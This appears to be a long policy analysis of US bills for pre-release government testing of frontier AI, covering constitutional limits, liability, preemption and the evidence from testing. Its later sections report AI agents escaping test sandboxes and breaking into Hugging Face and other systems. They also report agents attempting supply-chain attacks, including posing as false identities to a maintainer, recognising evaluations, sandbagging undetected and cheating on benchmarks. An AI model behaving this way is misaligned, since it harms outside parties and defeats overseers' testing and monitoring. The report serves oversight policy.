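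*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, by Barthold (2026) of the think tank TechFreedom, bases its case on two rights. The first is Americans' right to receive information, whatever its source. The second is companies' right to editorial control, which the Supreme Court confirmed in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media. Barthold says developers exercise this right when they choose training data, set a model's goals and design its guardrails.

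Courts have not settled whether these rights cover the release of a frontier model, and the answer may depend on what officials test. In July 2026 the digital-rights group EFF (2026) and others called a Federal Trade Commission proposal on the accuracy of AI systems a "viewpoint-based prior restraint". A rule on accuracy can lead officials to judge which statements are true. The government would have a better chance of defending a test of whether a model can write a working attack on a power grid, because that test concerns what the code does.

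Several limits would reduce the danger of abuse. The Cato Institute, in its analysis of a bill that would use private auditors, recommends content-neutral obligations limited to a short list of catastrophic harms. Anthropic's draft would let only a federal judge halt a model. The blogger thezvi argues in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that prior restraint could be good policy if it covered only the leading developers' biggest models and followed formal procedures that were hard to abuse. Even with these limits, a court might still strike down an approval law because it would be a prior restraint.

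A duty to admit testers does not prevent anyone from publishing, so this objection barely applies to it. Requiring developers to publish information as well may raise a different constitutional question. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that even disclosure requirements may violate the First Amendment. OpenAI's plan, which would require developers to publish the government's findings, would therefore be easier to challenge than a confidential test. To defeat an approval requirement, opponents would have to persuade courts that releasing a model is protected speech and that the security danger does not justify the restriction.

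### Relying on lawsuits and existing law

Lyons would rely on developers and the courts instead of mandatory testing. He argues that developers know their models best and have good commercial reasons to avoid a disaster, and that lawsuits strengthen those reasons by making companies pay for the harm they cause. In his view, court cases also gradually show which practices are dangerous, so a mandate would add costs but little safety. His main example is Mythos, whose dangers Anthropic found and contained without any government order. In September, Trump said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies.

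Lyons doubts that testing could do better. A drug has fixed chemical properties, but a language model may behave differently with each of an almost unlimited number of inputs. Developers cannot even eliminate hallucinations, the confident-sounding false statements that models make, so he sees no way for an official to certify a model as safe. He thinks a certificate would mostly create a false sense of security. That is a good reason not to treat approval as proof of safety, but testers can still find particular dangerous abilities in a model, which is how Anthropic learned what Mythos could do.

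Compensation is a poor remedy for the worst harms. A court can award damages only after people have suffered, and a company cannot pay more than it has. The victims of a cyberattack would also have to trace it to a particular model and persuade a court to hold the developer responsible as well as the hacker. In its objection to the Tennessee bill, NetChoice cited a White House principle that states should not penalise developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". In the cases that worry testers most, the third party is a hacker or a terrorist. If lawmakers applied that principle to lawsuits, they would remove much of the pressure that Lyons relies on.

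His confidence in self-policing also looks less justified than it did when he published the article in May. Two months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, even though the company had commercial reasons to prevent it. However, the breach is better evidence for supervising models during development than for testing them before release.

Unlike most of the other arguments, the argument for relying on liability would defeat mandatory testing as well as approval if it succeeded. For it to succeed, harms would have to be small enough to compensate and easy enough to trace, and developers would have to fear lawsuits enough to look for dangers they might prefer not to find. Congress could also combine liability with testing. The senators negotiating in September were considering both a duty for developers to take reasonable precautions and a power for government auditors to test their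 products. The auditors' results would help a court decide whether a developer had been careful.

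## The bills in Congress: who tests, who can block a release, and what happens to state laws

None of the main bills in Congress except the Sanders–Casar ban would create the open-ended approval system that opponents fear. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing, but a developer could still release a model that did badly. A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let the commerce secretary stop a dangerous model but would not require the government to test any. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would require both a test and action on the result.

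| Proposal | Models covered | Who examines them, and when | What follows a bad result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department, with no fixed number of days | A report and recommendations; the developer may still release the model | In the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025 |
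| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | "Covered foundation models", under Commerce Department regulations | NSA, for 30 days before release and possibly 30 more | The developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations first | Introduced 10 November 2026; in House committees |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Private auditors and assessors, on a regular schedule | The commerce secretary may suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced 23 July 2026; in House committees |
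| Senate draft (Thune, Klobuchar, Cruz) | Those with the most advanced capabilities | Under negotiation | The government may block release; the developer may go to court | No published text by mid-September |
| Cantwell framework | Systems capable of catastrophic harm | Government and independent experts, continuously, with an audit before release | The developer must meet federal safeguards before release | Policy outline of 7 October 2026 |

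Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Testing by the Energy Department

The oldest bill is the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Hawley and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the one in Anthropic's June framework. Every developer of a model above the threshold would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights.

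The testers would attack a model's safeguards with the skill of a sophisticated criminal. They would also look for "scheming", in which a model hides its abilities from its operators or tries to avoid being shut down. The programme would collect data on threats to civil liberties, competition and jobs as well, making it much broader than the weapons and hacking tests in most other proposals. The developer would receive a formal report, and the department would recommend ways to contain the dangers it had found.

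A developer that refused to take part in the programme could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The ban on release applies only to companies that have not joined or have not supplied the material the department asked for, so a developer that took part and did badly could still release its model and would not be fined.

Hawley and Blumenthal designed the programme mainly to inform Congress. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licences. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This approach suits a field with no agreed pass mark, but officials who found a serious danger in the first year would have no power under the bill to act on it.

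The bill covers a developer as soon as it takes steps to start training a model, so the department could ask for material months before a launch. But apart from classified testing, the bill sets no rules for protecting what the department collects, including the model's weights.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* has not moved since its referral to committee, according to Legisletter's tracker. Its main idea may return in a larger package drafted by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The draft, posted on her Senate site, has sections on an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" and an "obligation to participate", the same terms Hawley and Blumenthal used.

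### Review by the National Security Agency

Gottheimer and Lawler would give the job to the NSA, whose staff already have the security clearances to compare a model's abilities with secret information about real attackers. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, MeriTalk reports.

The force of this bill depends on what the NSA is allowed to recommend. A developer might need only a week to repair a weak safeguard at the agency's request. But if the agency could advise against releasing the model at all, its recommendation would amount to a veto. The deadline limits how long the agency can delay a release, but not what it can ask for.

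Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a shorter period. His bill would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights and technical details at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Companies that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. A company earning billions might accept that minimum, $36.5 million a year, to launch early.

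Warner also defines a frontier model by what it can do. The text on his U.S. Senate (2026) site covers any model that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. This would include a dangerous model built with too little computing power to reach a compute-based threshold. But nobody can be sure a model is covered until someone has tested it, so a developer could skip its own tests and claim that the law did not apply.

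In September, Senate Democrats proposed a bill for an AI Safety Board that would require earlier access to models, 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill. Warner's proposal may do better in the new Congress, since the law firm Crowell & Moring names him as a possible chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee.

### The FRONTIER Act's audits and emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the bills. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its requirements increase with the size of the developer:

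- Every developer of such a model would publish a report on its risks no later than the day of release. It would also tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer would also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it followed the framework. A company is large if, over the previous three years, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
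- A "very large" developer would also hire a licensed assessor to judge whether the framework was good enough. The thresholds here are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, again over three years.

The separate assessor could catch a weak framework, which the audits in Google's plan would miss. Assessors could demand unredacted records, interviews and access to the developer's systems, and would report at least every six months. They would also cover models used only inside the company. The developer would still choose its assessor, but only from those licensed by the Commerce Department, which could revoke a licence.

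Assessors would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill gives no number for either, so two honest assessors could easily disagree. A model that might cure diseases could pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a model for writing advertisements. The bill would protect licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. That protection might persuade cautious firms to become assessors, but it would also remove one reason for them to be careful.

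Developers would have to hire an assessor within a year after the department first licensed one with room for new clients, so a shortage of qualified firms could delay the whole system. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Congress's auditors would report every year on the state of the new market for assessors and on whether assessors were independent of the industry.

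The incident reports would cover loss of control over a model, theft of its weights, and deception that helps a model evade its developer's monitoring. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July breach of Hugging Face under this rule, even though the models involved were still in testing. Large developers would also have to send the department a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Violations of most of these rules would cost up to $1 million a day.

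Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", without first getting a judge's order. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A temporary order could last 45 days, and in most cases no court could review it until a final order replaced it. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. A person who deliberately violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years, and a company could be fined $10 million a day. Anthropic's October draft uses similar figures for a catastrophe, but would require a judge's order before anyone could stop a model.

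The word "imminent" may be less of a problem in the House bill than in Anthropic's draft. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be close, but the disaster itself may not have to be. On that reading, the secretary could stop a model that would help someone build a biological weapon over 18 months, though a court might read the phrase more strictly.

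The bill would also make this procedure the only lawful way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision responds directly to the kind of problem that arose in June, when officials used export controls against Anthropic's models without publishing their reasons. But officials could still avoid the procedure by citing another reason, such as keeping technology away from foreigners.

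Another weakness is that the Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is a little more flexible, since the energy secretary could propose any new definition, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it.

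### The Senate proposals and the kill switch

John Thune, the Senate's Republican majority leader, has been negotiating a separate bill with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They want to give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Under their bill, the government could block certain unsafe models, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026) writes in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* that the negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests and how much power the government would have. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to test their models.

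A duty of care with no required test would let developers decide how hard to look for dangers. A required test would give officials evidence to justify blocking a model and the developer something specific to dispute in court. The outcome of the argument over who runs the tests would therefore largely determine whether officials could use their power to block a model.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has answered that question in principle but has not written a bill. Under her framework, NIST would set safety standards, and both government and independent experts would test systems continuously. Independent auditors would check before release that developers met the standards. The framework also includes a duty to report loss of control over AI agents and an emergency hotline to China, according to MeriTalk. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so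 Cantwell may return as the committee's chair and decide which bills it considers.

Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, but it requires no test beforehand. The bill would be useful if every earlier check failed, but only if the developer still controlled the model, because a shutdown would not reach published or stolen copies.

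### One model under three bills

In a hypothetical case, a very large developer finishes training a model on day 0 and plans to release it on day 40. With its safeguards removed, the model can find unknown flaws in hospital computer systems and write working attacks on them with little human help. The relevant law is in force, and the agencies have the staff they need.

In a hypothetical case under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department requests a model's weights and the developer delivers them three days later. Within 35 days of the request, testers have shown that the model could shut down hundreds of hospitals. They advise the developer to let only approved security firms use its hacking abilities. On day 40, the developer releases the model to everyone, unchanged. It has still complied with the law because it took part in the programme and handed over what the department requested.

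If testing had lasted until day 90, the developer and the department might have disagreed over the launch. The bill sets no deadline for the testers and doesn't say whether a developer that has supplied everything required must wait for the results. The department could argue that a developer that leaves mid-test is not taking part, and the developer might wait rather than risk a penalty of $1 million or more a day.

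Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, the NSA gets access to the model on day 0, along with information on the developer's own tests and launch plans. On day 30, the agency extends its review because the first results are alarming. On day 50, it recommends stronger safeguards and a version for ordinary customers without the most dangerous hacking abilities. The developer finishes the work on day 65 and releases a considerably safer model, 25 days later than planned.

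If the NSA had not completed its review by day 60, however, the developer could release the original model. The models that take longest to examine are likely to be the most capable ones, so the deadline would most help developers release the models that officials need more time to review.

The FRONTIER Act could produce either of two outcomes. In the first, no government tester sees the model. On day 10 the developer's staff discover what it can do. They consult the company's safety framework and decide the safeguards are strong enough. On day 40 the company releases the model and publishes its risk report. The outside assessor last reported two months before training ended, so its next regular report may not arrive until about day 120.

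In the second, the assessor follows the project closely. On day 20 it concludes that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and tells the commerce secretary by day 23. The secretary decides that the danger leaves no time for a warning and issues a temporary order on day 25, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has until day 35 to request a hearing. If it waits until then, the secretary must decide by day 65. The temporary order would expire on day 70 at the latest, but a final order issued on day 65 would keep the model off the market until day 155.

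The outcome in that second case depends on the assessor noticing the danger before launch, because the bill doesn't require anyone to examine each new model before customers get it. The bill does require a special report within seven days once an assessor decides that new abilities have made its earlier findings out of date, and the Commerce Department can order an extra assessment at any time.

Congress could combine the bills. The Energy Department's report on day 35 would give the commerce secretary good grounds for an emergency order before the launch on day 40. The wording would need care, because the FRONTIER Act would invalidate other federal restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk unless the law behind them expressly referred to the act's emergency procedure. If Congress passed both that clause and the Gottheimer–Lawler bill unamended, developers might argue that the NSA's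 recommendations did not bind them in the most dangerous cases.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order. The draft also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. It would have given CAISI a permanent basis in law and authorised $100 million a year for it through 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The centre would have evaluated AI systems and written voluntary guidelines.

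As a single bill, the package might have had to pass through as many as eight House committees. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that the sponsors therefore split it up and introduced the safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Under this separate bill, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules and license the assessors, and CAISI would have no role.

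The sponsors also changed which companies the rules would cover. In June they defined a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The July bill lowered that revenue requirement but added the $1 billion spending test, and it created the separate group of very large developers. A laboratory that had spent $10 billion but earned only $4 billion over three years would have to hire an annual auditor but not an assessor.

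Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte thought the package's pieces could be recombined for a vote in December. Saxena also quotes Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, who said that large developers and safety advocates already agreed on disclosure and outside audits. By 18 November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. Trahan also wrote a revised version that month, but the terms described above come from the July bill.

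The greatest obstacle to agreement has been preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still have regulated how people used the models. The July bill would override state rules only on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reports, but it has no expiry date.

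This change could save some state laws that the June draft threatened. Trahan's office had said the draft would override California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on marking AI-generated content. Neither law is mainly about catastrophic risk, so both would have a good chance of surviving under the July wording.

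The laws on catastrophic risk are less secure. The July bill would bar states from enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas, but it does not define "new". Developers could argue that the word covers any state requirement that goes beyond the federal ones. A state could reply that an obligation already in its law is not new. Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by naming the state laws it wants to override.

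### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three states have their own frontier safety laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and information about new models, and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers less time to report an incident. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill shortly before the June draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

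None of this is government testing. California officials receive information about a model, but the developer does not have to give them the model to examine. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office listed transparency, auditing and whistleblower protections as what the June draft would take over from the three states.

The states' rules have already influenced Congress. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that lawyers at the firm DLA Piper thought the June draft borrowed from all three laws. The FRONTIER Act would keep a role for the states in enforcement by letting a state attorney general ask to receive developers' incident reports and sue a developer that broke the federal rules.

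### One national rule or a federal minimum

Supporters of preemption point out that a developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere. If California required one kind of audit and Illinois another, the company would have to satisfy both to offer the same product nationwide. The strictest state would in effect make the rules for people in the other 49, who cannot vote for its legislators.

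Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would help China and do little for consumers, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House argues AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. The White House would still let states enforce general laws on fraud and child protection.

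The national security argument for federal rather than state control is especially strong for testing. States generally lack the classified information that helps testers judge whether a model could assist a foreign government or a terrorist. If several states demanded access to an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, a thief would also have several more places to steal it from. A single federal test would be safer and cheaper than separate state tests.

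Supporters of a federal minimum want Congress to set basic requirements and let states add to them. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the June draft would turn today's state protections into "a federal ceiling" and leave legislators unable to respond to new dangers. He called this a "generational mistake" and said states had protected families and communities from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. The record on AI supports him so far, since three states have passed frontier safety laws and Congress has passed none.

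Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, said she would applaud serious regulation of dangerous AI but would not accept a law that restricted states' ability to protect workers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but opposed it because a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

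The dispute has divided people who agree that safety rules should be stronger. Industry groups such as the Business Software Alliance supported the June draft, while Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticised its preemption clause. The co-chairs of the House Commission on AI, including Lieu and Gottheimer, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Lieu and Gottheimer have both proposed tougher powers over AI models than existing law provides. If they and Trahan cannot agree on state laws, Congress may fail to pass a bill even with a majority in favour of some federal oversight.

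The patchwork argument is stronger as a warning than as a description of current law. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can follow three similar state laws without much difficulty, and Congress could base a national standard on what those laws have in common. Compliance would be much harder if 20 states wrote conflicting rules. Supporters of state power, however, have to explain why security testing should depend on where a company does business.

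Steinhauser's test is a sensible way to judge particular clauses. The FRONTIER Act would replace state rules on disclosure, audits and incidents with federal rules backed by larger penalties and the power to suspend a model, so a state would get something substantial in return for losing those rules.

The bill treats testing differently, because its definition of outside evaluation includes any state requirement that a developer give others access to its model for an assessment or obtain approval before release. States therefore could not create their own compulsory testing systems, and the bill would not create a federal one. Anyone who supports the bill but mainly wants mandatory testing would be giving up the states' power to require it in exchange for audits.

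Congress could remove that difficulty by overriding state law only where the federal law imposes a comparable duty. States would then keep their power to require testing until a federal testing programme was in operation. The Institute for Law & AI took a similar view of the June draft. It called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

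The three-year limit in the June draft was another possible compromise. It would have temporarily given developers one set of rules and forced Congress to return to the subject before the states lost their powers permanently. But three years is a long time in AI. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that started the present argument, appeared only two months before the draft.

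## Whether government testers can find the dangers in time

Bills that require testing are based on the assumption that examiners can find a dangerous ability before it does harm. Tests in 2026 found dangerous hacking abilities, but a test that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe. Some of the year's most serious accidents happened before a pre-release review would have begun. The American testing body also has little money and no permanent head.

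### Claude Mythos Preview

The most detailed public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body. In April it tested Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had alarmed Washington. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

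Those challenges test one skill at a time, so UK AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The network was an easier target than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to them. The model failed on a second network, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the section of ordinary office computers, so the test showed little about whether it could attack the equipment.

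About a month later, a newer version of the model took over the first network in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. A finding that a model can't do something may therefore go out of date within weeks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. AISI shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February, and the spring's models improved faster than that.

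The result also depends on how much computing power the testers use. UK AISI capped each attempt on the networks at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and expected a higher cap to produce better scores. A rich attacker could achieve more with the same model than the testers did.

High scores do not reliably predict harm, either. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on UK AISI's expert tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). Sceptics point out in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that its launch did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. An official who blocked every model with such scores would have blocked GPT-5.5. But the safeguards on the released version may have helped prevent a catastrophe.

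Anthropic had found the danger in Mythos itself, so UK AISI's test did not cause the restriction on the model. But the test gave the public an independent check on Anthropic, which some people suspected of exaggerating.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, is a better argument for outside testing. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes Astra as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within the limits people set. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post from the software security company Socket.

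On 28 September UK AISI published a less reassuring result. In its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people will install. Nobody had asked the models to attack those targets. The Next Web reported that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol.

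Both results can be right, because OpenAI simulated ordinary programming work while UK AISI looked for one dangerous kind of behaviour with the filters off. A developer can honestly report an overall improvement even if its model does worse in a situation the developer did not emphasise. That is a good reason to have somebody else choose some of the tests.

The public learned of the British result 25 days after the release began. OpenAI may have known earlier, since UK AISI had tested a pre-release version. Before the launch, OpenAI added a system that monitors Astra for unauthorised actions when customers let it use tools, but the company says it did so because of its experience using the model internally. The Astra case is therefore good evidence that government testers can find a problem, but much weaker evidence that their findings lead developers to change a release.

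Developers' safeguards against misuse have improved while government testers have been attacking them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found weaknesses in every system they examined. But when they compared two models released six months apart, the later model's safeguards against certain harmful requests took 40 times as much expert effort to defeat. AISI works with Anthropic and OpenAI on security, so it may deserve some of the credit, although the companies also had their own reasons to improve.

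### CAISI's published evaluations

CAISI's recent public evaluations mostly compare Chinese models with American ones. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model solved 32 percent of one set of hacking challenges, against 71 percent for GPT-5.5 and 46 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It was much closer to GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 97 percent on a competition test where GPT-5.5 scored 100. CAISI put it about eight months behind the American frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

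In July CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the Chinese model that prompted David Sacks's warning about the AI race that month, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. UK AISI separately found that other recent open models hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, keeping a dangerous American model from the public gives defenders roughly half a year before others can download a model with similar hacking ability.

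These comparisons are useful to officials judging the race with China, but they reveal little about whether CAISI can stop an American model from doing harm. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Its unpublished evaluations may include important discoveries, but neither supporters nor opponents of a mandate can use them as evidence.

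### Why a clean result proves little

A model that breaks into a test network shows testers that it can, but one that doesn't may still be able to, because the testers may have set the wrong task, used too little computing power or written poor instructions. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI amended its safety report to state that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

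A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. OpenAI lists this among the limits on its results, and has found Astra reasoning about how people will grade or monitor it. When staff told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. The experiment doesn't show that Astra hides its skills unprompted, but it means that a low score is no longer enough to establish that a capable model is harmless. Keeping a test secret is also hard. In April UK AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment, and the agent worked out the institute's name despite the testers' initial countermeasures.

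Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. UK AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Astra scored 100 percent on a public hacking benchmark, but OpenAI suspects that some of the benchmark's vulnerabilities had appeared in the model's training data. A rule that blocked any model above a fixed score could therefore stop a release because of an inflated score, or miss a model that had underperformed on the test.

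In biology, testers cannot safely ask a model to complete an attack and see whether it works, so they use harmless substitutes. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra has to predict how changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. The company consulted 14 outside experts about what score should cause concern and still says the threshold is difficult to set. Astra scored below it, which is mildly reassuring, but nobody knows how closely scores on this test track the ability to build a weapon.

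There is also no standard way to test AI agents in everyday use. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that earlier methods check only the final result. An agent that books the right flight passes, even if it made a serious mistake along the way. Examining every step reveals more but takes much longer, which matters when a law gives testers 30 days.

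### The Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July included one the company had not released. Its staff had disabled some of the models' restrictions for a test, and the models exploited software flaws to reach Hugging Face's systems, according to MeriTalk. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

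The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report on the incident.

A government test shortly before launch would have come too late. Running the same test earlier might not have helped either, because OpenAI already thought the models might be good at hacking and was trying to measure how good. It needed a test environment that could contain the models and monitoring that raised an alarm when they got out. An inspector who checked both would have had a better chance of preventing the breach than one who gave the models another hacking test.

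### Accidents in other tests

Other organisations then found that their own tests had gone wrong. After learning of OpenAI's breach, Anthropic reviewed its past evaluations and found three incidents it had missed.

| Who ran the test | How the models reached outside systems | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They escaped an isolated environment. | They broke into Hugging Face. |
| Anthropic | They reached the internet from an outside company's test environment, or while working with one. | They gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. |
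| UK AISI | The testers had deliberately allowed internet access. | Agents took 19 unauthorised actions; investigators found no resulting real-world harm. |
| Irregular, a private testing company | A configuration error left the environment connected to the internet. | A model broke into a real website. |

OpenAI (2026) explained in August that the invented name of the target in Irregular's test happened to match a real web address, and that the model mistakenly treated the real site as part of the exercise. Irregular also told OpenAI of related incidents involving other laboratories' models in the same environment, so some of these cases may overlap.

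UK AISI's accident is the most relevant to a government mandate. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that testers ran 122 times with seven models, after switching off the developers' filters. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The activity began on 25 July, and UK AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

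The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had internet access and no filters. Testers allow internet access because a real attacker would have it. UK AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that UK AISI is now restricting internet access during hacking tests and introducing monitoring that can block an agent mid-test. UK AISI ran its later experiments on Astra's supply-chain attacks entirely in simulation.

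Mandatory testing could spread the same danger, because more government computers would hold models with their protections removed. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring testers to meet security standards before they receive a model and to report their accidents afterwards. UK AISI published its mistakes voluntarily, but an agency that feared budget cuts might not.

### Testing before internal use

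OpenAI has already moved some checks to an earlier stage. Since the breach, models based on Astra have had to pass a behavioural evaluation before employees can use them widely, and then go through a period of restricted use. The company also encrypts saved copies of the model and monitors its tool use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that a model this good at hacking needs safeguards during development as well as before deployment, because it might act without authorisation even if no criminal gets hold of it.

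A law could bring in government testers at that point, before a developer's staff start relying on the model. Officials would have more time, and a bad result would not force the company to cancel a public launch. A bad result could still be expensive, since developers use new models to write software and speed up their research. They would have a strong reason to argue that a model was still "in testing" long after hundreds of employees had begun using it. The law would need to define internal deployment by what the model can access and how many people use it, so that a company could not postpone the review by calling it something else.

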